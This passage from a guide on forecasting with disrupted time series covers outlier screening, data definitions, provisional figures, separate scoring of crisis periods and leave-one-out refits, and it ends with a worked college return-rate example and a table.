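2. **Plot the outcome rate with its margin of error,** and mark known events such as a lockdown. With many series, a simple screen can flag extreme values. According to *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), economists have discarded values more than six or ten times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The looser rule picked out 79 values in 22 US series between 1960 and 2014. It is better to investigate such values before deleting them.
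3. **List the definition of each input by year,** along with its share of missing values. A change like the one in the coding of cancer records can make a recent window misleading.
4. **Note which figures are still provisional,** and run the backtest on the figures available at each past date.
5. **Score crisis and normal periods separately.** SUERF's *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements* recommends this because a few extreme quarters can dominate an average error.
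6. **Refit the model without each unusual year,** and see how far the forecast moves.

Suppose the return rate at a college with 200 such students a year was 70% from 2010 to 2018, 71% in 2019 and 62% in 2020. The table shows how a simple average changes when the college leaves out one of the last three classes.

| Class left out | Forecast from 2018–2020 | Forecast from 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
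| None | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| 2018 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 2019 | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 70.1% |

Leaving out the 2020 class raises the three-year forecast by 2.8 points, more than its standard error of about 1.9 points. How well the short window works therefore depends on whether 2022 resembles 2020. If the college has no good reason to expect either outcome, the full history is safer, because leaving out 2020 changes its forecast by only 0.7 points.
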